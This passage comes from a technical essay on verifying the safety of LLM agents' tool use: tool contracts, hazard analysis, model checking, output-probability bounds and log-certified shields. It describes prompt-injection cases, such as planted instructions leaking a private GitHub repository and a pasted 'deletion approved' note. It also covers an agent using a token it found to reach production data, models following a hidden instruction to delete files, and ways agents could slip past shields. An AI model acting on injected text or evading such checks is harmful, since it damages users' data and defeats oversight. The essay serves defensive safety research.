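Contracts usually come from documentation, which may be wrong or out of date. Liu and colleagues extracted structured descriptions of their tools from official documents and usage notes, and their theorem assumes the resulting contracts are correct. A proof that relied on a contract based on Railway's web dashboard, where users could undo a deletion, would have treated the deletion at PocketOS as reversible.

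ToolGate checks the postcondition after the tool has run, so only the precondition can prevent a harmful irreversible call. On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 29.4 percent of attempted calls, 17.6 percent because of preconditions and 11.8 percent because of postconditions. The tool had therefore already acted in two-fifths of the rejections. This does no harm if the tool is a search engine, but a payment tool might transfer the money and return a receipt that lacks a required field. ToolGate would discard the receipt, the state would still show the bill as unpaid, and the software would try the next candidate tool, which may pay the bill again. One of the paper's examples follows the same pattern with weather services, where the first omits the humidity and ToolGate queries a second.

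The precondition check also has to cover the arguments of the call. In the published algorithm, ToolGate checks the precondition before it generates the arguments, so the check can establish that the operator confirmed something, but not that the operator confirmed deleting a particular file. In their rejection counts, Liu and colleagues include invented values, such as false file identifiers, among the precondition failures, so the version they tested apparently did inspect arguments. A safety proof would need to state explicitly that the check covers them.

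A proof by induction requires the invariant to hold in the initial state. ToolGate fills in that state from the user's request and the conversation so far. The entries in its examples are harmless, such as the topic of a video. But if the same step recorded a confirmation because a pasted document contained the words "deletion approved", the first forbidden deletion would pass every check. At PocketOS, an invariant that the agent cannot write to production data would have been false from the start because of the token the agent found.

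Mediation fails when the agent can cause the same effect another way. An agent with a general command line can delete a file without calling the deletion tool, so that tool's contract never applies. Writing a contract for the command line itself would require predicting what arbitrary programs do. It is usually easier to withhold the command line or run it where it cannot reach production data or credentials.

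People and other programs also change the environment without going through the agent's tools. In the paper's worked example, a contract for listing files accepts a result only if it matches the directory contents already recorded in the state. If another program has added a file in the meantime, ToolGate rejects the correct listing. That mistake is harmless, but the same kind of mismatch could leave the agent's records listing a backup that somebody has deleted. A rule that permits deletion only when a backup exists would then allow the agent to delete the last copy.

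### Rules from a hazard analysis

A proof is useful only if its rules cover the harms that matter, and checking tool calls one at a time is a poor way to find them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague, and lets the agent move the meeting. The agent's e-mail about the new time reveals the appointment to her colleagues. Listing the events was harmless by itself because the user may see her own calendar, and e-mailing the people at the meeting was harmless by itself because they needed to know it had moved. The leak came from combining the two, and no attacker was involved.

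Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and autonomous vehicles, to find such combinations in advance. The analyst first lists everyone the system affects, here the user and the other people at her events, then writes down what each of them values and could lose. For example, the user could lose privacy through a leak, and her colleagues could lose prompt notice through a delay. The analyst then identifies which system behaviour could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes requirements against them.

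For the calendar agent, this leads to two requirements. Notification e-mails must not contain private information unless the user authorizes it, and the agent must promptly tell the other participants about every change. Software can't enforce sentences like these, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into precise specifications. The first becomes a rule about information flow. It marks an event's details as private from people who don't attend, treats anything derived from private data as at least as private, and forbids e-mails containing data that their recipients may not see. The second becomes a rule about order, which requires each change to an event to be followed directly by one e-mail to every participant.

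Enforcement depends on labels that show which data are private and which tools send data outside. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, offers such labels only as optional hints. Doshi and colleagues propose to make them mandatory, and to have software outside the agent intercept each call and decide whether to block it, require it, let it through or ask the user. Any proof must therefore also assume that the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues think the labels are probably trustworthy for a company's own tools, but call for additional safeguards, such as certification, in an open market.

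The rules can also conflict. The most cautious policy in the paper forbids all e-mail once the agent has listed the events, because anything a language model has read may influence what it writes later. But the notification rule requires the agent to send e-mails after it moves a meeting, so an agent that has listed the events could never move one, which would make it safe but useless for its main purpose. The paper mentions less restrictive options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the e-mail, or allowing only preapproved templates.

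Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a model of the system written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches all execution traces up to a chosen size. Without the rules, it quickly found traces in which private data reached an outside e-mail address. With the rules, it found none, and harmless traces remained possible, such as creating an event, moving it and informing the participants. The result covers only the modelled tools and traces within the size limit. Doshi and colleagues left the software that would intercept a real agent's calls to future work.

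### Checking states instead of sequences

Alloy's search is an example of model checking, which explores every behaviour of a model to see whether any breaks a rule. If one does, the checker usually returns the sequence of steps that broke it, which an engineer can use to repair the rule or the tool. Testing can also find such sequences, but only a complete search can show that there are none.

Checking every sequence of calls separately soon becomes impractical. An agent with 40 types of call can make 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, different sequences of ten calls, which would take a computer more than 300 years to check at a million per second. A model checker can search abstract states instead. If ten true-or-false facts are enough to decide whether a call is dangerous, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abstract states and, with 40 possible calls in each, 40,960 pairs of state and call. The checker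 follows each pair to its possible next states and marks every state it can reach from the start. Once it finds no new states, the answer holds for sessions of any length. If the outcomes have known probabilities, the recursion from the file example covers a horizon of ten calls by visiting each pair at most ten times.

Checking an abstract model is sound only if the model allows everything the real system can do. If a call can have different results in two real situations that share an abstract state, the model has to include both results. The checker may then raise false alarms about sequences that could never happen, but its proofs are still valid. If the model leaves out a possible result, the checker can report a harmful system as safe.

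Adding facts removes false alarms, but each new fact doubles the number of possible states. If the file agent needed its three facts separately for each of 20 files, it would have 60 facts and about 10¹⁸ possible states. This growth, called state explosion, also happens when several agents work together. Three agents with 1,024 states each have more than a billion joint states. Dantas and colleagues add that the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in general, for questions about what outcomes groups of agents can force when each agent has a perfect memory but sees only part of the situation.

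### Plans of thirty actions and tasks of hundreds

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Plans in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, may run to hundreds of actions, and they report that none of their 38 studies shows model checking at that scale. One reason is that these systems build a model from the text of the agent's plan. A longer plan tends to mention more objects and conditions, and the number of states grows exponentially.

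Checkers can verify larger structures if they are fixed in advance. AgentProof, a checker covered by the survey, verifies workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows in its evaluation, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent violated a policy requiring a human checkpoint. But most deployed agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete graph to check beforehand.

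A proof by induction concerns the rules for calls rather than any particular plan, so the limit of 30 actions doesn't apply to it. The deletion rule for the file agent holds at call 500 just as it does at call 1, and it covers plans the model makes up as it runs. Agent-C, another system in the survey, also enforces rules about the order of calls, by restricting what the language model can generate so that a forbidden call never appears. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent. The survey rates the certainty of this kind of result as very low because it comes from two studies in closed domains. The effort also shifts from computing to writing, because someone has to provide a correct contract for every tool that could break the invariant.

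### Bounding what the language model writes

All the proofs so far treat the language model as free to choose any permitted call. Another approach uses the model's own probabilities to try to bound the chance that it produces a harmful text. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, so its outputs form a tree in which each path from the root is one text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful texts would give the exact probability of harm, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²² texts of just five tokens, too many to enumerate.

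Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the likely branches of the tree of possible outputs. PCTL is a logic for statements such as "the probability of eventually reaching this state is below 1 percent". At every step, their tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a cap *k*. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state, where generation stops. A scoring method assigns a number to each partial text, for example by counting gendered words, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of reaching a given score.

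The runs covered between two and ten tokens. The largest model, built for a five-token continuation by Mistral-7B, had 260,351 states and 500,790 transitions, and LLMCHECKER took about thirteen and a half hours to build and check it. The table lists selected runs to show how much the cuts may leave out. Its last column is α raised to the number of tokens, which is the share of the model's output that the search is guaranteed to cover if the cap never takes effect. If the cap does take effect, the share can be smaller.

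| Run by Gross and colleagues | Tokens | Threshold α | Cap *k* | States | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, male-gendered words | 5 | 0.8 | 15 | 255,085 | 33% |
| Gemma-7B, copied text | 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 1,823 | 59% |
| Llama-2-7B, readability | 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 20,953 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2B, male-gendered words | 2 | 0.9 | 32,000 | 9,637 | 81% |

Gross and colleagues correctly describe their results as exact for the reduced process, but these could be misread as exact for the real model. If the terminal state counts as harmless, the computed probability is only a lower bound for the real model. An upper bound has to count all the leftover probability as harmful. For Mistral-7B, the computed probability of male-gendered words was 3.65 percent, but the threshold alone could have sent up to 67 percent of the output to the terminal state. Even over two tokens, lowering the cap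 from 32,000 to nine reduced the probability for Gemma-2B from 0.005 to 0.004.

This method is especially poor at catching rare harms, because they tend to sit in the unlikely branches that it discards. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) deliberately search for those branches in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They fix one prompt and use a classifier or a list of banned words to label partial answers as harmful or harmless. An answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so harmful answers form an absorbing unsafe set. The probabilities of the harmful branches found so far add up to a lower bound on the true probability of harm, however much of the tree remains unexplored. This bound is sound, meaning that it is certain and needs no confidence level.

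Nazeri and colleagues guide the search using the average difference between the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. The algorithm repeatedly extends the partial answer that best combines high probability with activations that point in the harmful direction. A poor guide makes the search less productive but can't make the bound false, because only branches that the classifier labels as harmful count towards it.

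The experiments used Microsoft's Phi-4 and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with answers of up to 128 tokens. In one, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for help making a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and an unmodified output distribution, the search established that the probability of harm was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer, which gave a 95 percent binomial upper confidence limit of 5.2 percent. The true probability could lie anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

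A safety certificate needs an upper bound on the probability of harm, but the bound that Nazeri and colleagues establish with certainty is a lower one. Their method can prove that a model is capable of harm and supply the harmful answers for retraining, but the assurance that harm is rare still comes from sampling. In principle, the tree could also give a certain upper bound, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the completed answers found harmless. To certify a risk of at most 1 percent, those answers would have to account for at least 99 percent of the model's output probability, and a budget of 1,000 tokens is enough for only about eight full-length answers.

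Bounding the probability of forbidden output is much harder for agents. A session of 500 calls may involve tens of thousands of tokens, and each tool result changes the prompt for the next call. Each model update would also invalidate the bound. A tool contract that holds for any controller avoids these problems because the software refuses forbidden calls, regardless of how likely the model is to generate them.

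### Harms that fit into a rule

Tool contracts and model checking cover only what somebody can write down as a rule about recorded facts. No precondition can ensure that a medical summary is accurate or that a letter doesn't mislead its reader. An agent can also do damage through steps that each follow the rules, for example by approving a bad deal with a supplier after getting every required signature.

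Many irreversible harms are simpler than that. Deleting production data without approval, paying more than a set amount and overwriting the only backup all happen through tool calls, which software can recognize and block before they run. Software can also prevent some harms that involve several calls. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions caused an agent to read a private repository and publish its contents. To prevent this, software would only need to record that the agent has read private code and block public posts from then on. This rule would also block some legitimate posts and leave some work unfinished, but that will often be worth it to prevent a harm that can't be undone.

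The more serious difficulty is writing the rule correctly. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was well formed in 96.1 percent of cases but had the right meaning in 24.8 percent, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. A checker given a wrong formula can pass a dangerous plan. This is a strong reason not to let a language model write safety rules unsupervised, but a weaker argument against proofs for irreversible calls. Those calls are a small share of what agents do, and a person can review a dozen rules line by line.

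Even a correct rule may leave some risk if the tools are unreliable. For example, a precondition can require a successful backup before each deletion, and it then follows by induction that no deletion happens without a backup on record. But that backup may still fail to restore the data, and an operator has to estimate the probability of failure from logs.

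## Bounds computed from logs, valid for any model behind a shield

To estimate how often a tool fails, an operator needs the state, the call and the result, which most agent software already logs. Baheri and Wei use such logs to compute an upper limit on the worst-case reach probability. The limit holds for every model whose calls pass through a given shield, so an operator can replace the model without repeating the calculation. It may still be wrong if the logs happened to be unrepresentative or if an engineer described the environment incorrectly.

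### What the engineer supplies

An engineer chooses which facts the abstract state includes and catalogues the call types. A call type can be narrower than a tool, so deletions inside and outside a production directory can have separate entries. One entry, HALT, ends the session and hands control to a person. For each combination of state and call type, the engineer must also list every state that could come next, but doesn't need to assign probabilities.

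The shield's list of permitted calls always includes HALT. Control engineers call a shield a safety filter, which Wang and colleagues divide into a monitor, a fallback controller and a scheme for intervening. An agent's fallback can be to halt, because it doesn't have to keep steering as a vehicle's fallback does.

If the model proposes a forbidden call, the software can either end the session or refuse the call and ask for another. The rule-based shield in *MENTOR* (2026) sends the agent the passage of the manual that the call violated and a suggested alternative. A refused call doesn't change the environment or count toward the horizon. Baheri and Wei's bound holds however the software responds, because a model combined with a rule for handling refusals is itself a controller that makes only permitted calls.

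The method makes four assumptions about the environment. The Markov property holds for the chosen facts, and unsafe states are absorbing, as in the file-deletion example. HALT leads to a safe state unless harm has already occurred. The fourth assumption, which Baheri and Wei call controller independence, is that the probabilities of a call's outcomes depend on the abstract state and the call type, but not on which model made the call.

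### Budgets fixed before anyone reads the logs

Each combination of state and call forms a row of the transition model. The frequency with which each possible next state followed in the log estimates its probability in that row. The difficulty is determining how far off these estimates may be.

Standard error limits assume a fixed number of trials, but an agent may use a tool more or less often because of what happened earlier in the log. An agent that gives up on a tool after the first failure leaves short records that end in failure and long records of mostly successes. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, analyse an extreme version of the problem, in which an analyst keeps collecting data until a confidence interval looks favourable. They show that some stopping rules end, with probability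 one, with an interval that excludes the true value, even if each interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. According to them, most earlier methods of this kind contain a version of this error.

Baheri and Wei avoid it by committing to a data budget *n*₀ for each row before anyone examines the logs, then using exactly the first *n*₀ outcomes. Whether a visit counts is therefore settled before its outcome occurs, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies even though the visits are not independent. If a row has fewer than *n*₀ observations, the method ignores them and allows any probabilities for the listed outcomes. Such a vacuous row can loosen the bound but can't make it false.

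Many operators will already have looked at their logs. Baheri and Wei recommend that they set some data aside or use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that is valid at all sample sizes at once. Kueffner and colleagues found that their tool, which uses such sequences, needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. However, their tool could choose which actions to try, which isn't possible with an existing log.

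The confidence set for a row contains every probability distribution over the listed outcomes that lies close enough to the observed frequencies. The measure of closeness is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The permitted distance, or radius, is

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^{k}-2)\,R}{\delta}},$$

where *k* is the number of possible next states and *R* is the number of rows. The factor 2ᵏ − 2 comes from requiring the estimate to be accurate for every group of outcomes at once, and *R* from requiring accuracy in every row. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the sets contain the true probabilities. The radius shrinks with the square root of the budget, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many observations.

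### The worst call and the worst probabilities

With known probabilities, the recursion for the file agent takes the worst call in each state. The robust version restricts it to the calls that the shield *D* permits, and also takes the worst probabilities in each confidence set *C*:

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

As before, the value is 1 in unsafe states. It is 0 once the agent has halted, and 0 in every other state when no calls remain.

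The inner maximum is easy to find by starting from the observed frequencies and moving as much probability as the radius allows from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous one. The amount moved is at most β/2, because probability moved from one outcome to another counts twice in the L1 distance. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives algorithms for a wider class of such problems, with running times close to that of the ordinary recursion.

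The calculation stays this simple because the worst-case probabilities for each row can be found separately. The 2026 introduction to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls uncertainty sets with this property sa-rectangular and explains that general sets don't allow the same simplification. Treating rows separately makes the bound somewhat pessimistic, since the worst values for different rows might never occur together.

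### A three-call example

Suppose an agent without write access can request it, and each request succeeds with probability 0.9. With access it can write, and each write causes irreversible harm with probability 0.02. Otherwise nothing changes. The horizon is three calls.

If the probabilities are known, an agent with access and one call left has a 0.02 chance of harm. With two calls left, the chance is

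$$0.02+0.98\times0.02=0.0396.$$

Without access, one remaining call can't do harm, because the agent would spend it on the request. With two calls left, the chance is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. With three, the request either succeeds and leaves two calls for writing, or fails and leaves two calls without access:

$$0.9\times0.0396+0.1\times0.018=0.0374.$$

The known-model worst case is therefore 3.7 percent.

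Now suppose the operator has only logs, with 1,000 observations of each call, and that these happen to show frequencies of exactly 0.9 and 0.02. There are two rows with two possible outcomes each, and δ is 0.05, so

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}\ln\frac{2\times2}{0.05}}=\sqrt{0.002\times4.382}=0.0936.$$

Half of this, 0.0468, moves to the worse outcome in each row. For a write, that raises the probability of harm to 0.0668. For a request, the worse outcome is success, because access makes harm possible, so the probability of success rises to 0.9468. The same steps then give the certified bound. The table also shows the results for 100,000 observations per row, where the radius is a tenth as large.

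| Quantity | Known probabilities | 1,000 observations | 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moved to the worse outcome | 0 | 0.0468 | 0.0047 |
| Request succeeds | 0.9 | 0.9468 | 0.9047 |
| Harm with access, one call left | 0.02 | 0.0668 | 0.0247 |
| Harm with access, two calls left | 0.0396 | 0.1292 | 0.0488 |
| Harm without access, two calls left | 0.018 | 0.0633 | 0.0223 |
| Harm without access, three calls left | 0.0374 | 0.1256 | 0.0462 |

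The certified bound is about 12.6 percent with 1,000 observations and 4.6 percent with 100,000. The actual risk is 3.7 percent in both cases, and the rest of the bound accounts for uncertainty from limited data. An operator who accepts a risk of at most 5 percent would need about 49,000 observations per row before this agent could keep both calls.

### Why a new model needs no new certificate

Baheri and Wei's theorem puts three probabilities in order. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs,

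$$V_T^{\pi}(s)\ \le\ V_T^{*}(s)\ \le\ \bar V_T(s)$$

for every starting state *s* and every controller π that makes only permitted calls. The left-hand term is the risk of the model in use, the middle term is the true worst case over permitted controllers, and the right-hand term is the bound from the logs.

The left inequality holds because the maximum is over a set of controllers that includes the model in use and any new model behind the same shield. The right inequality holds whenever the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, because the maximum over those sets is then at least the true value. Neither step depends on which model produced the logs, so a careful model's logs can support a bound for a reckless one, as long as they contain enough observations of the calls that the shield permits.

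The confidence sets don't depend on the shield either, so the bounds for all possible shields are valid simultaneously. An operator can therefore choose a shield after studying the logs and certify it with the same logs, without splitting the data as statisticians often must.

The environment, interface, permissions, abstract state and definition of harm have to stay the same for the bound to hold. An update that makes a tool less reliable changes the probabilities, and a new tool adds rows with no data. A new token can add permissions that the engineer's description omits, like the one the agent found at PocketOS. A change in the starting state is less serious if the abstract state records it, because the theorem gives a bound for each starting state. In the three-call example with 1,000 observations, an agent that starts with write access has a bound of 18.7 percent.

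Controller independence is the easiest of the four assumptions to break by accident. Suppose the catalogue has one entry for deletion, and the model that produced the logs deleted only temporary files. A new model that tends to delete configuration files would cause harm at a different rate through the same entry. Baheri and Wei require the call type or the abstract state to record every argument that matters, such as the file path. Recording more arguments adds rows, and each row needs its own data.

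### Choosing which calls to forbid

A shield that permits only HALT has a bound of zero, so some shield always meets the risk budget. The task is to find one that also leaves the agent useful. Checking every combination of forbidden calls would take too long, so Baheri and Wei use a greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step.

The search starts with every call permitted and computes the bound. If the bound is above the budget, the search finds the riskiest permitted call in each state that the worst controller would visit, then recomputes the bound with each of those calls removed one at a time. If any single removal meets the budget, the search picks the one that leaves the bound highest, to avoid restricting the agent more than necessary. Otherwise it picks the removal that reduces risk most relative to a penalty, which depends on how often a reference controller that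 pursues the task makes that call in that state. Where possible, the search also avoids removals that would make the goal unreachable. It continues until the bound meets the budget.

The search weights forbidden calls, so it first removes those that the task never needs. Simply counting them would give poor results, because the smallest set of forbidden calls that protects an agent often keeps it from getting past the start.

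More data justifies giving the agent more freedom. In the three-call example, with a 5 percent budget and 1,000 observations, the shield would have to forbid either the request or the write, so the agent could not do its job. With 100,000 observations, the shield can permit both. The true worst-case risk then rises from zero to 3.7 percent, still within the budget.

The weights can be misleading if they come from sessions without a shield. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that when blocking a call changes what an agent proposes next, logs of unshielded sessions may not reveal the true trade-off between safety and usefulness. The certificate is still valid because it covers every sequence of permitted calls, but an operator can't use those logs to predict how often a shielded agent will finish its task.

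### Earlier shields and what they guarantee

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a shield that blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one available in the same state. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that these local comparisons don't limit the risk of a whole run. In their example, two actions each pass the check, but a controller that takes both exceeds a 10 percent limit on that risk.

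Baheri and Wei also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both enforce a limit on the probability of harm and permit every safe controller. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each room offers an action that is certain to cause harm, and the limit is 50 percent. A controller that takes the harmful action in only one room stays within the limit, but one that takes it in both exceeds it. When the agent is in one room, the shield can't tell what it would have done in the other. To enforce the limit, the shield must block the harmful action in at least one room, even for a safe controller that would take it only there. Baheri and Wei don't claim that their greedy search finds the least restrictive shield.

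*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having the agent declare in advance how it will divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. The shield then permits exactly the controllers that are safe under the worst probabilities in the confidence sets. In the three-call example, with 1,000 observations and a 5 percent risk budget, this could permit one write in about three out of four sessions, chosen at random, instead of forbidding writes altogether. It is less clear how a language model would declare this division.

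An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also limits the risk of the whole run, but its method requires exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace these with intervals estimated from a simulator, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. In three simulated environments, with two variants each, their robust shields met the required safety probability whenever there were enough samples to build a shield. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often fell below that probability with small and moderate samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the measured probabilities are rough.

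Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fixed dataset, as Baheri and Wei do. Their shield permits an action if some sufficiently safe continuation exists, without counting risk the agent has already taken. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar shield and states that an agent may still reach a state where the guarantee fails. The existence of a safe continuation is weak assurance for a language model, because nobody can make the model choose it.

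Baheri and Wei's contribution is to obtain the guarantee for every permitted controller from logs that somebody else's agent produced, without choosing which calls it made or assuming a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities. They don't present the guarantee itself as new, since shields provide it by construction.

### Tests on a grid

Baheri and Wei first used a seven-by-seven grid whose probabilities they set themselves, so that they could check the certificate against a known risk. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one within 16 moves. The central three-by-three block is unsafe, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst controller enters the block almost every time.

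The search used 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10 percent to produce a shield with a certified bound of 7.2 percent. The shield's exact worst-case risk was 0.9 percent. It disallowed moves into the central block and left a route around it. Each controller ran for 40,000 episodes. A controller that always chose the most dangerous permitted move entered the block in 1.0 percent of episodes, while the rates for a competent controller and a random one rounded to zero.

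The guarantee concerns the random draw of the logs, so a single successful shield is weak evidence for it. Baheri and Wei therefore drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each. The true worst-case risk stayed within both the certificate and the budget every time.

| Logged episodes | Average certified bound | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
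| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The true risk rose with more data because the shields became more permissive. If the method failed for 5 percent of datasets, it would succeed 100 times in a row only about 0.6 percent of the time, so it is probably more cautious than its stated confidence level requires. The bounds were also far above the true risk. When Baheri and Wei kept the first shield and recomputed its bound from 120,000 episodes, the bound fell to 2.3 percent.

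The shield is cautious partly because the method discards data. The first shield forbade 50.5 percent of the available combinations of state and call, but would have forbidden only 25.5 percent if the method could have used every observation. Confidence sequences might close part of that gap.

### Tests with a hazard absent from the logs

The second environment is a simulated file system, and the file-deletion example is a simplified version of it. The agent has to make an authorized change in production, but only after getting confirmation. It can cause harm by changing permissions in production without confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting a file elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 sessions of a scripted agent that never did either.

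Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs, with a budget of 5 percent, and repeated the test with 200 random seeds. One shield treated the observed frequencies as exact, a common shortcut called a plug-in estimate. Since the hazards never appeared in the logs, it gave them probability zero, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial controller behind this shield caused harm with probability 1. A certificate computed for the scripted agent's own behaviour also showed zero risk, but it gave no protection when the adversary took over.

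The robust shield held the adversary's risk to zero and forbade four of the 96 combinations of state and call (4.2 percent). A simple rule against any call with fewer than ten observations was equally safe but forbade 80.2 percent. A Bayesian shield forbade 8.3 percent. With all five shields, a competent agent completed the task in 99 percent of sessions.

The robust shield stopped the unseen hazards because their rows were vacuous. When a row lists harm as a possible outcome and has too few observations, the calculation treats harm as certain. Baheri and Wei's formula gives even a row with 4,000 harmless observations a margin of about three percentage points if harm is on its list. A bound of zero therefore suggests that, after four removals, the lists left no permitted path to harm. In that respect the result is more like a proof from tool contracts than a statistical estimate.

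### Seven controllers behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then kept the robust shield and replaced the scripted agent with language models from the Qwen2.5 family (2024). They used three sizes at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Including the scripted agent, they tested seven controllers, each for 150 sessions with the shield and 150 without it. The models received the full transcript but never the abstract state. When the shield refused a call, the software asked again, and it halted the session on the fourth consecutive refusal.

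None of the 1,050 shielded sessions ended in harm. At 95 percent confidence, each controller's harm rate is therefore at most 2 percent, and the average rate across controllers is at most 0.29 percent. The published results for five of the controllers also show how the shield affected their work.

| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
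|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

At temperature 0, the largest model caused harm only when it followed the hidden hostile instruction. The shield blocked only the 39 deletions resulting from that instruction, so the model's success rate didn't change. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before obtaining confirmation. After a refusal, it often went back for the confirmation, and its success rate rose more than tenfold. Halting at the first refusal would have prevented that improvement. At temperature 0, the smallest model always began by proposing the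 forbidden permission change. It never completed the task, and its sessions always halted safely.

The experiment shows that one shield can work with different controllers, but it is a weak test of how well the method would work with a stronger model, because six tools left little room for ingenuity. The theorem doesn't depend on a model's ability, because it already covers the worst permitted sequence of calls. But a capable model might find an effect that the catalogue omits, such as writing a script that another program later runs, and the environment would then no longer match its description.

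### Outcomes that nobody listed

The list of possible next states is the hardest part of the description to confirm from data. If a write has never corrupted a backup in a million logged calls, the probability of corruption is probably small, but the log can't show that it is zero. Kueffner and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, a finite sample can't rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability. Baheri and Wei's guarantee holds only if the engineer's lists include every outcome that can occur. The confidence level doesn't account for outcomes missing from those lists, since δ measures only the chance that the logged sample is unrepresentative.

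One remedy is to list every state as a possible outcome of every call. This is always valid but makes the bound much looser. On the grid, it roughly doubled the radius. In the file system, by the same formula, every call other than HALT would carry a margin of about five percentage points for harm, even if harm never followed that call in 4,000 observations. Two such calls would exceed the 5 percent budget, so the agent could hardly begin its task.

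Another remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives guarantees under either this assumption or a known list of transitions, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer the same choice. If the minimum is 0.001, an overlooked outcome of a call would appear at least once in 3,000 independent trials with a probability of about 95 percent. If the minimum is one in a million, the same probability requires about three million trials. An engineer can sometimes justify a minimum for a simulator with known rules, but it's hard to see what would justify one for a cloud service, where a rare software fault might have any probability.

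For a tool with a narrow interface, the documentation and source code may make it possible to list every effect the tool can have. A tool that can only append to one file, for example, has few possible effects. This method is hard to apply to general tools such as a command line, for the same reason that contracts for them are hard to write.

### Facts that the abstract state leaves out

The Markov property fails if the abstract state omits something that affects the outcome, as the file agent's would without the confirmation fact. Baheri and Wei bound the effect of small departures from the property. If histories with the same abstract state give outcome probabilities that differ by at most η in L1 distance, the certified bound needs to rise by at most *T*η/2 over a horizon of *T* calls. With η = 0.01, this increase is 5 percentage points for ten calls and 250 for 500 calls, which makes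 the 500-call bound uninformative. Keeping the increase for 500 calls to one percentage point would require η to be no more than 0.00004.

The logs can reveal some violations. Baheri and Wei test whether a row's outcomes vary with the previous abstract state. They found no violation in the 160 testable rows of the grid or the 15 testable rows of the file system. When they removed the confirmation fact, the test flagged four of seven testable rows.

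A clean result from this test doesn't establish the Markov property. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) expresses the property as a sequence of conditions, one for every earlier time, and the preceding state is only part of that history. Testing more of the history soon leaves too little data. When Baheri and Wei added the preceding call to the test, none of the grid's rows had enough observations. In the file system without the confirmation fact, the number of flagged rows fell from four to two, although the fact was still missing.

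The estimates of η are too noisy to set a useful margin for the bound. The grid is Markov by construction, yet the largest measured difference there was 0.14, and a check with shuffled data showed that chance alone could produce up to 0.17. Using 0.14 as the value of η would add 112 percentage points to the bound over 16 moves. An operator therefore has to choose η on other grounds, such as knowledge of how the tools work. If the test leads an engineer to add a fact to the abstract state, the new state depends on the data, so Baheri and Wei advise certifying it with separate logs.

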